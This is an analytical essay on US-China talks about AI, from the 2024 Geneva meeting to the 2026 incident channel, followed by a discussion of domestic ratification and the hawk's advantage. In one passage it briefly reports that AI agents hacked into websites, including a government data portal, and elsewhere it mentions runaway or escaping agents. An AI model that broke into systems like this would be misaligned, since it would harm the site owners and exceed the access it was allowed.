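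Neither delegation went to Geneva to reach an agreement, so the lack of one does not make the talks a failure. Their main weakness was that they assigned no follow-up work. The delegations set up no working group, and neither promised to answer any question by a set date. The two governments cooperated a little at the UN that year, each co-sponsoring the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, but the resolutions were not binding.

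The two governments were still discussing a second round when Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024. Neither has fully explained why it never happened, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The American election probably played a part, because by the autumn Chinese officials had little reason to prepare carefully for talks with people who might be out of office in January. The bigger reason seems to be that the Americans had ruled out discussing chips, the subject Beijing cared about most, which left Chinese diplomats with little to gain from coming back. A year later, when Bessent was willing to bargain over tariffs and export controls, Chinese negotiators attended one round after another.

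### Lima: one sentence about nuclear weapons

The most precise AI commitment the two governments have published came from Biden's last meeting with Xi, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House said the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary included the same point. The presidents also agreed that their armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly, which is too vague to hold either government to.

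The nuclear sentence is better because it names a single decision and leaves it to people. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles, and the United States had already made the same commitment alongside Britain and France in 2022. The sentence also doesn't cover every risk. An AI system that analysed radar and satellite data could wrongly report incoming missiles to a president with ten minutes to decide. He would still control the decision, as promised, but he would base it on false information.

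Both leaders and officials contributed to the Lima statement. China had suspended official arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, so the specialists who would normally have discussed such a statement were not meeting. The presidents' meeting allowed the two sides to agree on it anyway. But the wording came from cautious officials, who had used similar language in American policy documents for years.

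Nothing visible followed the commitment. Biden had nine weeks left in office, and the new Trump administration focused on tariffs in its first months of dealing with China. Two years later, the commitment was still a useful benchmark. After the Shenzhen summit, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, referred to it and noted that Bessent was now describing a much wider range of military operations.

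### Beijing: a calendar of meetings

The AI result of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 is the hardest to determine. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) begins with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. It then covers Xi's visit to Washington in the autumn and each country's promise to support the other as host, with the United States hosting the Group of 20 (G20) summit and China hosting APEC.

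Scholars at Fudan University credited the meeting with making AI dialogue more practical. But if the presidents agreed on particular words about AI, Chinese diplomats were not using them four months later. On 7 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about reports that the two countries might hold AI talks within weeks. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered only that the two sides were in communication about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). She may have been protecting an announcement that was not ready, but she could easily have mentioned a decision by the two leaders, and spokespeople in Beijing usually like to do so.

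The promised visits mattered more for AI than any known exchange between the presidents on the subject. They gave Trump and Xi three more occasions to meet before the end of the year, and at each one both governments would want something to announce. A dialogue on AI is easy to announce because it needs no money and no vote in Congress.

### Washington: the same text with two names

Bessent and He Lifeng's teams did the preparatory work in New York the weekend before Xi's visit. China Daily carried an official Chinese description of their exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which in diplomatic language usually means that they also disagreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports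 that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That is the closest either government has come to a public threshold, but the summit's published results do not include it.

The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own account the next day. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* later quoted the AI passages in English.

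| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese Foreign Ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The leaders agreed "on the establishment" of it |
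| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warning line | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| The term itself | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |

Apart from the name, the two texts on AI are so close that officials must have worked from a common draft, even though this summit looked more like personal diplomacy than the others. Such close agreement is unusual for Trump's talks with Xi, which American and Chinese accounts often describe very differently.

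Washington and Beijing have a minor disagreement over what to call the technology. After the talks Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name super intelligence. By Friday night the White House was saying that the two leaders had agreed on it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint, the Foreign Ministry said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but suggested that everyone keep discussing the matter as the technology developed, in effect politely declining. Two days later a ministry spokesman was still saying "AI". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that "super intelligence" appeared in the ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting only where Trump was speaking.

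The difference in names could matter slightly in practice. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at nearly everything, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the system involved fell far short of that. "AI incident" is broad enough to cover a minor crash by a driverless car. Both governments evidently have the same technology in mind, and an agreed definition of an incident would make the difference in names harmless.

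The two governments disagree more deeply about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, supported talking to China but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry linked the talks to global governance. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he called for a global system of AI governance with the UN at its centre and described dialogue with Washington as an important way to help AI benefit everyone. He also listed "respect" before fairness and reciprocity as a basis of the relationship. The White House's version in May did not include that word.

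For now the two governments can hold the same meetings for different reasons. The disagreement will cause trouble if they try to agree on anything wider. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gave an idea of what Beijing hoped to do next. This commentary account, which has links to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. It then set out three possible directions for the talks:

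- The two governments would agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one of them failed to report.
- They would place AI governance within broader exchanges, so that other countries could have a say.

The first two suggestions are practical and close to what Bessent wanted, but Kratsios had in effect already rejected the third. The remark about the lack of time helps explain why the September text has so little substance. Negotiators with a few days to produce something for their leaders will reasonably agree on a channel and decide later what to use it for.

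Trump's caution may have helped the deal as much as his enthusiasm. He wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Talks and a warning line fit that position because they restrain no company and slow no project, so a president who disliked regulation could accept both without changing his mind.

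Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the working groups that came out of the summit, which could stop disputes from escalating. Their view seems fair for trade, where the new Board of Trade had begun work that week. It is harder to apply to AI, since neither government announced an AI working group.

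### Shenzhen: what Bessent heard

Before the next meeting, observers expected Trump and Xi to bring the incident channel closer to working. Bessent encouraged this expectation in a New York speech on 10 November, saying the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

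The leaders met on 19 November, but neither government announced any progress on the channel at the time. The next day, Bessent told CNBC about the understanding on military AI, referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted a third version from him: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This version is the narrowest because it covers only the launch of an operation. Under it, a general could order an attack and then let machines choose the targets.

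None of these versions appears in a written statement, as VOA reported. Global Times carried Xi's general call for human control of AI, which is consistent with Bessent's account but only weak evidence for it. A rule that covers all AI would also cover military AI. But Xi had said almost the same thing at the White House in September, when he spoke of keeping AI's development "always under human control", and no American official claimed then that he had made a military commitment.

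Several things could explain the gap. Xi may have repeated his usual sentence and Bessent may have interpreted it as a military promise. The presidents may have agreed on what Bessent described, and Beijing may have left it out because the People's Liberation Army had not cleared it. Or Trump may have made the military point himself and taken Xi's lack of objection for agreement, much as he had with the name in September.

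Some evidence suggests that the idea was more than a misunderstanding. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". So American officials had been thinking about human control at least nine days before the leaders met, and had probably raised it with the Chinese. But Bessent also had a reason to play up the military understanding, because it was the most concrete achievement he could present on television. Officials had warned before the trip that no agreement on the Board of Trade would be ready, and he gave no specifics about the leaders' "robust discussion" of trade.

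Bessent, a US cabinet member, has reported a spoken understanding that Beijing has not published. Two years earlier, the Chinese government included human control of nuclear weapons in its own summary of the Lima summit, so it has no general objection to publishing such commitments. If Xi accepted a broader one in Shenzhen, Beijing could publish it after Miami without conceding anything more. If it never does, readers will have good reason to doubt Bessent's account. In late November, according to TechRadar, neither government had publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

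In the Chinese account of the meeting, Trump also called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, according to *Доналд Тръмп*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In the same account, the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship and to carry out their existing agreements. The plan could include AI commitments, but nothing published so far connects the two.

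Trump's public remarks that week seemed inconsistent. At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", though it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it". But he told reporters after Shenzhen that he was open to reasonable regulation.

These remarks are less contradictory than they look. Trump objects to rules that come from an international body or hold back American companies. An agreement between two presidents about their own armed forces does neither, nor does a warning line. He could also accept modest regulation at home while rejecting it from abroad. His position still rules out a lot. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and Trump would probably see such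 standards as a first step toward the kind of rules he opposes. A limit on training more powerful systems would conflict with his position even if only two countries signed it, because it would hold back American companies.

### Did the November round take place?

No official announcement or news report has confirmed that the two governments held the AI round they had promised for November.

Only one report, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave an exact date. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had formally confirmed a meeting for the 27th and were preparing it within the trade talks, with several contacts in person and online about the agenda and who would attend. There are reasons for caution. The report named no official who had given the date, and it described the September agreement as a promise to meet again in the fourth quarter, whereas the two governments had both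 specified November. The 27th was also the day after Thanksgiving, when much of official Washington is on holiday, so it would be a strange, though not impossible, day for American officials to choose.

Three days before the supposed date, Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was set for November. Abiri welcomed the incident channel as a good first step but noted that a warning system only starts to work once something has gone wrong. He thought the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

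The second round may have taken place quietly, since officials sometimes prefer to hold technical talks out of public view and a video meeting between mid-level staff would attract little attention. China's openness about the September exchanges in New York makes this less likely. Chinese state media reported them the next day, and the Commerce Ministry soon called them the first AI dialogue under the trade talks. Beijing likes to be seen talking to Washington as an equal about AI, so it would have had little reason to hide a second meeting.

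Washington could also argue that the Shenzhen summit fulfilled the promise. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, the American text required only an "exchange" by November, and the two presidents did exchange views on AI. But if that counts, the dialogue consists only of what the leaders say about AI when they meet, and nobody has yet begun the work on definitions that the Chinese negotiators had reportedly put off until November.

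The round most likely slipped. Governments often miss such dates, and a delay of a few weeks would do little harm to a dialogue that both sides still want. A delay would matter mainly because the November date was the one part of the September agreement on AI that outsiders could easily check. They cannot tell whether the two governments have kept a promise to exchange views on risks and benefits.

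### What to expect in Miami

The next chance to repair this is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and that they would meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In September, each leader already planned to attend the summit the other was hosting.

AI will have to compete with trade for time at the summit, because the trade truce expires less than four weeks later and the tariff cuts for the Board of Trade are still undecided. Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, set out Beijing's hopes on 3 December. He wanted the fourth meeting to end the year well and proposed making 2027 a "year of implementation", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* (2026). He listed four priorities for the relationship: diplomacy between the leaders, economic and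 law enforcement cooperation, careful handling of Taiwan and other core interests, and coordination on global governance. AI could come under global governance, but that is again the heading the White House likes least.

A modest success in Miami would be to set a date for the next AI round and name the officials in charge. Bessent and He could do both without their presidents, and they might, because they need something to bring to the summit. A larger success would be a written version of the Shenzhen understanding in both languages. Kyle Chan of Brookings said before Shenzhen that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported, and nothing since then has made one more likely.

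### Officials in 2023-24 and leaders in 2026

The two governments have made more commitments on AI under Trump than they did under Biden. Trump's meetings with Xi produced a dialogue, an incident channel and a spoken understanding about military decisions, while the Biden years produced an agreement to talk, one meeting and one sentence about nuclear weapons. The difference is small and depends partly on how one counts, since the dialogue they set up in September revives the one they agreed on at Woodside, with a different pair of officials in charge. Of all these commitments, only the incident channel would give officials something new to do on the day an AI system caused trouble.

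The earlier period produced more precise language. The Lima sentence specifies which decision must stay with humans, and both governments published it. Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding cover far more military activity but leave its limits unclear, and only one government has spoken of it. The September texts give the name of the dialogue and the month of its next meeting, but they do not describe the incidents that the new channel is for.

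Follow-up has been poor in both periods. Biden's officials took 181 days after the Woodside summit to hold talks in Geneva, and held no more after that. The officials responsible for the September 2026 agreement would match that pace if they held a proper round by late March 2027, so it is too early to conclude that they have done worse. But their agreement, unlike the Woodside one, set a deadline, which has apparently passed.

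The comparison also gives leaders slightly too much credit, because the circumstances changed along with the method. When delegations met in Geneva, an AI agent breaking into another country's computers was mostly hypothetical. By September 2026 OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, and both governments could imagine the same happening to them. Biden's officials might also have agreed on an incident channel if they had been negotiating after such incidents. Chan's explanation, which also has little to do with personal diplomacy, is that Trump feels able to approve AI talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead.

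Officials and leaders worked together in both periods. Biden and Xi had to meet before the sentence on nuclear weapons could appear, and Bessent and He negotiated the channel that their presidents announced. The clearest difference in 2026 is that the leaders meet more often. After Geneva, Biden's officials had to wait six months for the next summit, and by then Biden was about to leave office. If the November round is delayed, Bessent and He can set a new date at another leaders' meeting within weeks.

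## How does the need for approval at home shape what a leader can concede?

When Trump and Xi reach an agreement at a summit, other people still have to accept it. In Washington these may be senators, agency heads, company chiefs or voters, and in Beijing ministers, generals or senior Party figures. If enough of them refuse, the agreement fails, however well the two leaders got on. One reason to involve leaders in AI talks is that they may win acceptance at home for terms that an official could not.

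### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, gave political scientists their standard model of this problem, the two-level game. A negotiator bargains with a foreign counterpart at one table and with his own constituents at another, and both must accept the same text. Putnam uses "ratification" for any process by which people at home endorse a deal or carry it out, including a Senate vote or a trade union's decision to cooperate with an austerity programme that the government has agreed with foreign lenders. The people ratifying a deal can only accept or reject it. If they want different terms, the negotiators have to reopen the international talks.

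A negotiator's win-set is the range of deals he could get approved at home. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. Their size depends heavily on what people at home expect to happen without a deal. An American senator who thinks a runaway AI agent could shut down a port next year will accept a flawed warning system, while one who thinks this is science fiction sees nothing to lose by rejecting it.

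Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Each government was divided over its own promise. In each, a minority already wanted the policy the other countries demanded but could not get it through. The summit gave that minority a new argument, because rejecting the policy now also meant losing what the other countries had offered. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, although he privately favoured the stimulus. The governments kept almost all their promises, but Carter's domestic advisers delayed the full rise in oil prices until after the 1980 election.

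AI talks could create similar openings. Gong Ke, the Chinese expert who favours mandatory incident reports, could cite a promise to Washington as a reason for Beijing to require them.

The Bonn summit also suggests that a divided government can be easier to deal with than a united one. Putnam explains this with an example in which two agreements, A and B, are on offer. Of the people whose approval matters, 45% would accept only A, 45% would accept only B, and 10% would accept either. Each agreement then beats having no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can win approval for whichever one the other country prefers. If opinion were more united and 90% would accept only A, B could not win approval.

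Governments also make promises in good faith that they then cannot keep, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. An American president could sincerely promise to warn Beijing about serious AI incidents but fail to do so because no federal law requires AI companies to tell him about them. Chinese officials would see only that no warning came, and could mistake a gap in American law for cheating. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a government that deliberately withheld a warning could claim that its companies never reported the incident.

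### An invented negotiation over disclosure

In an invented example, China and America are negotiating how much each must tell the other after a serious AI incident. At 0 they would say nothing, and at 100 they would hand over everything, including the AI system's full records and the methods they used to detect the incident. The people whose approval counts in China will accept at most 40, because they are afraid of revealing too much. Those in America demand at least 50, because they think a vaguer warning would be useless. China's win-set therefore runs from 0 to 40 and America's from 50 to 100. Because the two don't overlap, the delegations cannot reach a deal by bargaining more cleverly with each other.

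Now suppose an American president with a reputation for toughness tells the sceptics at home that 35 is enough. A warning at that level would name the affected networks and describe the attack but leave out how it was detected. The sceptics believe him and lower their minimum from 50 to 35. Any figure from 35 to 40 would now pass in both countries, although China has not moved.

Chinese negotiators would push for 35. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed decades ago that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom. If the American negotiator can show that his approvers at home would reject anything below 38, the worst deal he can get rises from 35 to 38. Splitting the difference between 38 and 40 would then give him 39, instead of the 37.5 midway between 35 and 40.

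The risk is that neither government knows the other's limit exactly. Suppose the Americans believe that Beijing can go up to 40, but China's security services will accept only 37. A deal would still be possible if the American minimum were 35, but not if it were a firm 38.

| Situation | America's minimum | China's maximum | Deals that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 40 | None |
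| The president persuades the sceptics | 35 | 40 | 35 to 40 |
| He is held to a firm minimum | 38 | 40 | 38 to 40 |
| The same minimum, with China's limit misjudged | 38 | 37 | None |

Negotiators often misjudge politics in each other's countries. Putnam reports that those at Bonn were usually wrong about it. American officials, for example, did not understand Schmidt's political strategy at home.

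Schelling's point complicates the choice of negotiator. Foreigners prefer to deal with a head of government because he has more favours to hand out than an official and usually more goodwill at home. But he is also easier to push, because they know he can get more accepted at home. Putnam notes that a country that only wanted better terms might do well to send a clerk. Bessent can tell He Lifeng that he needs Trump's approval, while Trump has no superior to cite when he deals with Xi.

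The invented scale also oversimplifies American opinion. A duty to disclose would bind both countries, so AI companies might object that 50 was far too much, while intelligence agencies might want to learn a lot from Beijing and reveal very little. Because some Americans would reject a deal for going too far and others for not going far enough, a president could not win them all over just by negotiating a higher number.

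### Why a hawk may be able to concede more

Richard Nixon made his name as an anti-communist, and in 1972 he became the first American president to visit the People's Republic of China. Many people concluded that only someone like him could have done it. The hawk's advantage is the more general claim that a leader known for toughness can make peace or concessions with less political damage than a leader known for wanting them. The two main explanations are that the public may trust a hawk's judgement that a concession is safe, and that the opposition may have less reason to attack him.

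*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models the first explanation. It assumes that leaders know more than voters about the state of the world and that voters are unsure how ideological their leader is. If a leader who dislikes cooperation proposes it anyway, voters can reasonably infer that circumstances require it, but if a dove proposes it, they cannot tell whether circumstances have changed or he is just doing what he always wanted. Under some conditions, a leader's chances of re-election even improve as his proposal becomes more out of character.

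Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), showed exactly where the dove's problem comes from. They modelled how politicians judge arms-control treaties, with this formula for how satisfied each politician is:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of resources that the politician's country spends on its military, and f is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else. The second is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival, and g measures how much the politician cares about that benefit, so hawks have a high g.

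In an invented example, both countries spend 0.25 and a treaty would cut each to 0.15, but the rival secretly plans to stay at 0.25. A hawk with a g of 1 scores 1.25 if nothing changes and 1.225 if only his own country cuts, so he would refuse to sign if he knew about the plan. A dove with a g of 0.64 scores 1.07 if nothing changes and 1.09 after the one-sided cut, so he would sign even if he knew. Legislators who know less than the dove therefore cannot take his signature as evidence that the treaty is safe.

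Sceptics could have the same suspicion about an AI agreement. If a president who had always wanted companies to publish more about their accidents agreed to share incident reports with Beijing, sceptics would learn little about whether sharing them was safe. They would learn more if Trump accepted a restriction, because he dislikes regulating AI. His reputation on regulation may therefore matter as much here as his reputation on China.

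The second explanation rests on partisan incentives rather than trust in the leader's judgement. According to the summary in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025), Kenneth Schultz argued in a 2005 article on risky peace offers that diplomacy moves a hawkish party's leader towards the political centre, where he may gain votes. A dovish opposition can hardly attack him for doing what it had been recommending, and his own party has partisan reasons to stay loyal. A dove is in a worse position because his hawkish opponents gain by calling him weak.

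The American treaty record fits both explanations. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms-control treaties with Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, all of which Congress eventually approved, and Democrats signed six, of which it approved four. With so few treaties, the difference in success rates is not statistically significant. Nor does the record show how much of the opposition to Democratic treaties came from real fear and how much from party politics. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a very hawkish senator and a very partisan one behave the same way.

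They conclude that doves can get such deals too, but must concede more at home. A dovish president can win over a hawkish defence specialist in Congress by giving him something he wants, usually more military effort in an area the treaty doesn't cover. Other legislators then follow the specialist's lead. They have good reason to do so even when they know about the bargain, because a specialist who knows the facts would demand much more for backing an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Barack Obama, for example, agreed to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons to win support for his New START treaty with Russia.

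Carter and Obama offered extra defence spending to win approval at home for their treaties with Moscow, which does not seem to have objected. A future Democratic president who wanted an AI agreement with Beijing might similarly have to offer tighter chip controls or more spending on military AI. Beijing might object, especially to the chip controls, and the measures needed to win approval in Washington could then prevent the agreement.

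### What the experiments found

Historical cases are a poor way to test the hawk's advantage, because hawks and doves take office at different times and meet different opportunities. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving similar groups of people different versions of the same story. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used a series of these experiments to test how people react when a hawk or a dove seeks better relations with an enemy. Hawks had an advantage at home, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see such a hawk as a moderate.

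These results support both explanations. A leader whom voters see as a moderate is harder for the opposition to attack, and a leader whose judgement voters trust can ask them to accept a risk. The finding about failure is perhaps the most useful for AI, because a warning system might well fail the first time it is needed, and a president who expects to take all the blame will not want to set one up.

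Other research mostly agrees. Goldfien lists a 2023 study of gender and peacemaking by Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz among those that found cooperative policies win more support when hawks carry them out. Joshua Kertzer, Deborah Jordan Brooks and Stephen Brooks were more sceptical. In two national survey experiments, they found that Americans have weaker stereotypes about the parties on foreign policy than on domestic issues. Voters who do not expect a Republican to be especially tough abroad will not be especially impressed when he makes peace.

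Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argued that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may face liabilities in the rival country that could offset their advantage at home. People there have good reason to doubt the sincerity of a man who has threatened them for years. Their leader, if he is an experienced negotiator, may care less about whether the hawk is sincere than about whether he can deliver what he offers. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred rightists, because they could do what people on the left only talked about.

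### When a tough reputation does not help

All this assumes that voters notice an agreement, and often they don't. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty. In the same survey, 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% nothing at all, according to Kreps and colleagues. An arrangement for reporting AI incidents would probably attract even less attention than a treaty on nuclear missiles. Trump could then agree to one without much public anger, but so could a president known as a dove.

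The people who pay attention to an AI agreement will be those with the most to lose from it. Putnam expected groups facing concentrated losses to have special influence over ratification. Here, these would include the companies that had to report their own accidents. They will want to know who sees the reports, and the president's toughness on tariffs will not persuade them to accept a reporting duty.

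The first explanation for the hawk's advantage depends on leaders having better information than the people they need to persuade. That is a fair assumption about Soviet missiles, which spy satellites could count, but a weaker one about frontier AI, because the company that built a system usually understands it better than any government. A senator who wanted to know whether a disclosure was safe might reasonably trust an independent engineer over the president. The informed specialist that Kreps and colleagues describe is therefore more important for AI than for missiles, and harder to find in Congress.

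A hawk may also not want the deal. Suppose the tough president in the invented negotiation could persuade his sceptics to accept 35 but personally wanted at least 45. China would go no higher than 40, so there would be no agreement, even though Americans would have approved one. Putnam points out that the chief negotiator has a veto in practice. In 1919 perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also have accepted. Woodrow Wilson refused to consent to them, and the Senate never ratified the treaty.

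Hawks may also refuse for tactical reasons. Because their threat to walk away is credible, they may reject a decent offer before an election in the hope of a better one afterwards. In Kreps and colleagues' model, the most hawkish president never signs anything, because he won't tolerate even the smallest cut that would satisfy the rival. A moderate hawk does better because he is willing to sign, and legislators know he would do so only if the treaty were safe.

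The public may also approve of a friendly gesture without approving of a major concession. Nixon's trip to Beijing was popular and required the United States to give up relatively little. To establish full diplomatic relations, Washington had to break its formal ties with Taiwan and end their defence treaty. Nixon had told the Chinese that he meant to do this in his second term, but he resigned over Watergate first. Carter, a Democrat, established full relations in 1979. So in the most famous example of the hawk's advantage, a hawk began the rapprochement, but a less hawkish president made most of the concessions. On AI, agreeing to a dialogue is like Nixon's trip. It would be much harder to win approval at home for handing over the details of an embarrassing failure at an American laboratory.

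*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) helps to identify which AI concessions a hawk could win approval for at home. It distinguishes disagreements about facts, where everyone might want the same policy if they had the same information, from disagreements about values, which no amount of information will resolve. A hawk can help with the first kind, such as the mostly factual question of whether an incident report would reveal how American agencies detect break-ins, by showing that the facts favour cooperation. But whether the United States should help the Chinese Communist Party at all is mostly a question of values, and someone who thinks it should not will probably conclude that Trump has gone soft.

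A leader who repeatedly relies on a tough reputation to make concessions also weakens that reputation. Kreps and colleagues point out that if leaders regularly act against type, the labels "hawk" and "dove" stop meaning anything. Trump met Xi three times in 2026 and called him his friend. Trump's tariffs may still convince some people that he would never concede too much to Beijing, but those who have mainly watched the summits may doubt it.

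### Approval without elections

Xi never has to win a competitive election, so the hawk's advantage cannot work for him in the same way. Goldfien argues that doves are better placed to make peace in such systems because they want to cooperate and voters cannot punish them for it. He expects democratic hawks and autocratic doves to have the best prospects of building better working relations between rivals, and the two to make an especially promising pair.

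His evidence comes from two such pairs. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev ended the Cold War, and Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat made peace between Israel and Egypt. The cases differ in many other ways, including geography and the balance of power, which strengthens his claim that the leaders mattered. But because both cases had the combination he favours and both ended in success, they cannot show how often such pairs fail or how often two hawks succeed.

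Most Western analysts would call Xi a hawk, given his military pressure on Taiwan. Trump and Xi would then only half match Goldfien's ideal pair, with Xi the less promising of the two. That should lower expectations of a general reconciliation, but it matters less for a warning line, because a hawk who intends to keep competing for decades has his own reasons to want to hear about a runaway AI system before it reaches his power grid.

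Autocrats still need some people's approval. Putnam gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. In China, the equivalent could be the army or the security services refusing to let a civilian ministry share what they know. Beijing may have left the Shenzhen understanding on military AI out of its account because the People's Liberation Army had not cleared it. If so, that would be a failure of ratification in Putnam's sense, which does not require a vote.

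Goldfien does not think that a tough reputation would help an autocrat much with the elites who can hold him to account, because they usually know a lot about foreign affairs and don't have to guess at the facts from his character. This is convincing for an old subject such as Taiwan. But AI is newer, and a general who has spent his career on missiles may know little about how an AI agent escapes from a test. He would then have to rely on someone else's judgement, and a hardliner's assurance might well count for more than a dove's.

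Outsiders also struggle to tell how much Xi depends on other senior figures. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and in 2022 he took a third term as Party leader and filled the top ranks with allies. He probably has less to fear from rivals than his recent predecessors did. But to deliver accurate warnings under an agreement, he would need ministries and companies to report incidents honestly, and officials who are afraid of him may be slower to admit that something has gone wrong.

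Chinese public opinion has some influence too, although the government does a lot to shape it. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about a hypothetical crisis over islands that both China and Japan claim. People were more willing to accept their government backing down when it gave certain justifications, such as China's identity as a peaceful nation. On AI, the government can often avoid having to justify a concession, because it controls most of what people read about the talks. A Chinese citizen who relied on the official account of Shenzhen would not have known that there was a military understanding.

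This freedom makes it harder for a Chinese negotiator to use Schelling's tactic, because foreigners doubt that a powerful one-party government is unable to overrule its own people. Jessica Chen Weiss, an American scholar of Chinese nationalism, has argued that Beijing can more credibly claim to be constrained by public opinion if it allows protests that would be risky to suppress later. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the government let angry crowds surround the US embassy in Beijing. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, it kept protesters off the streets, which left it more room to settle.

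The wording of an AI incident report is unlikely to provoke street protests. If Chinese negotiators say that their security services will go no higher than 37, the Americans will have to decide whether to believe them without protests or a Senate vote count as evidence of that limit.

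## Does it help when leaders negotiate in person?

Supporters of leader-driven diplomacy think it matters a lot that leaders see each other state their positions in person. If Xi told Trump over lunch that China's security services would go no higher than 37 on the invented disclosure scale, Trump would have watched him say it, while Bessent's team would not. Supporters also argue that leaders can make trades no ministry could, that messages are distorted less when fewer people relay them, and that a leader's promise is worth more than an official's. All four claims are partly true. The last is the weakest, and it matters most for any AI agreement that has to outlast Trump's presidency.

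### Reading the other leader

Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that two leaders who meet can become surer of each other's aims than game theory predicts, even when they have good reason for distrust, because the human brain has systems for working out what other people intend from the cues they give off in person. Many scholars are more pessimistic and dismiss what leaders tell each other as cheap talk. Trump can only guess whether Xi means to keep a promise, for example, because Xi would want to look sincere either way.

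Leaders strongly believe in meeting in person but have struggled to explain why it helps, according to a University of Birmingham news item on Holmes's research. His explanation relies on mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. Their role in humans is still disputed. Even if they help someone see that a man is reaching for a cup, knowing whether he will keep a promise about military software in two years' time is much harder.

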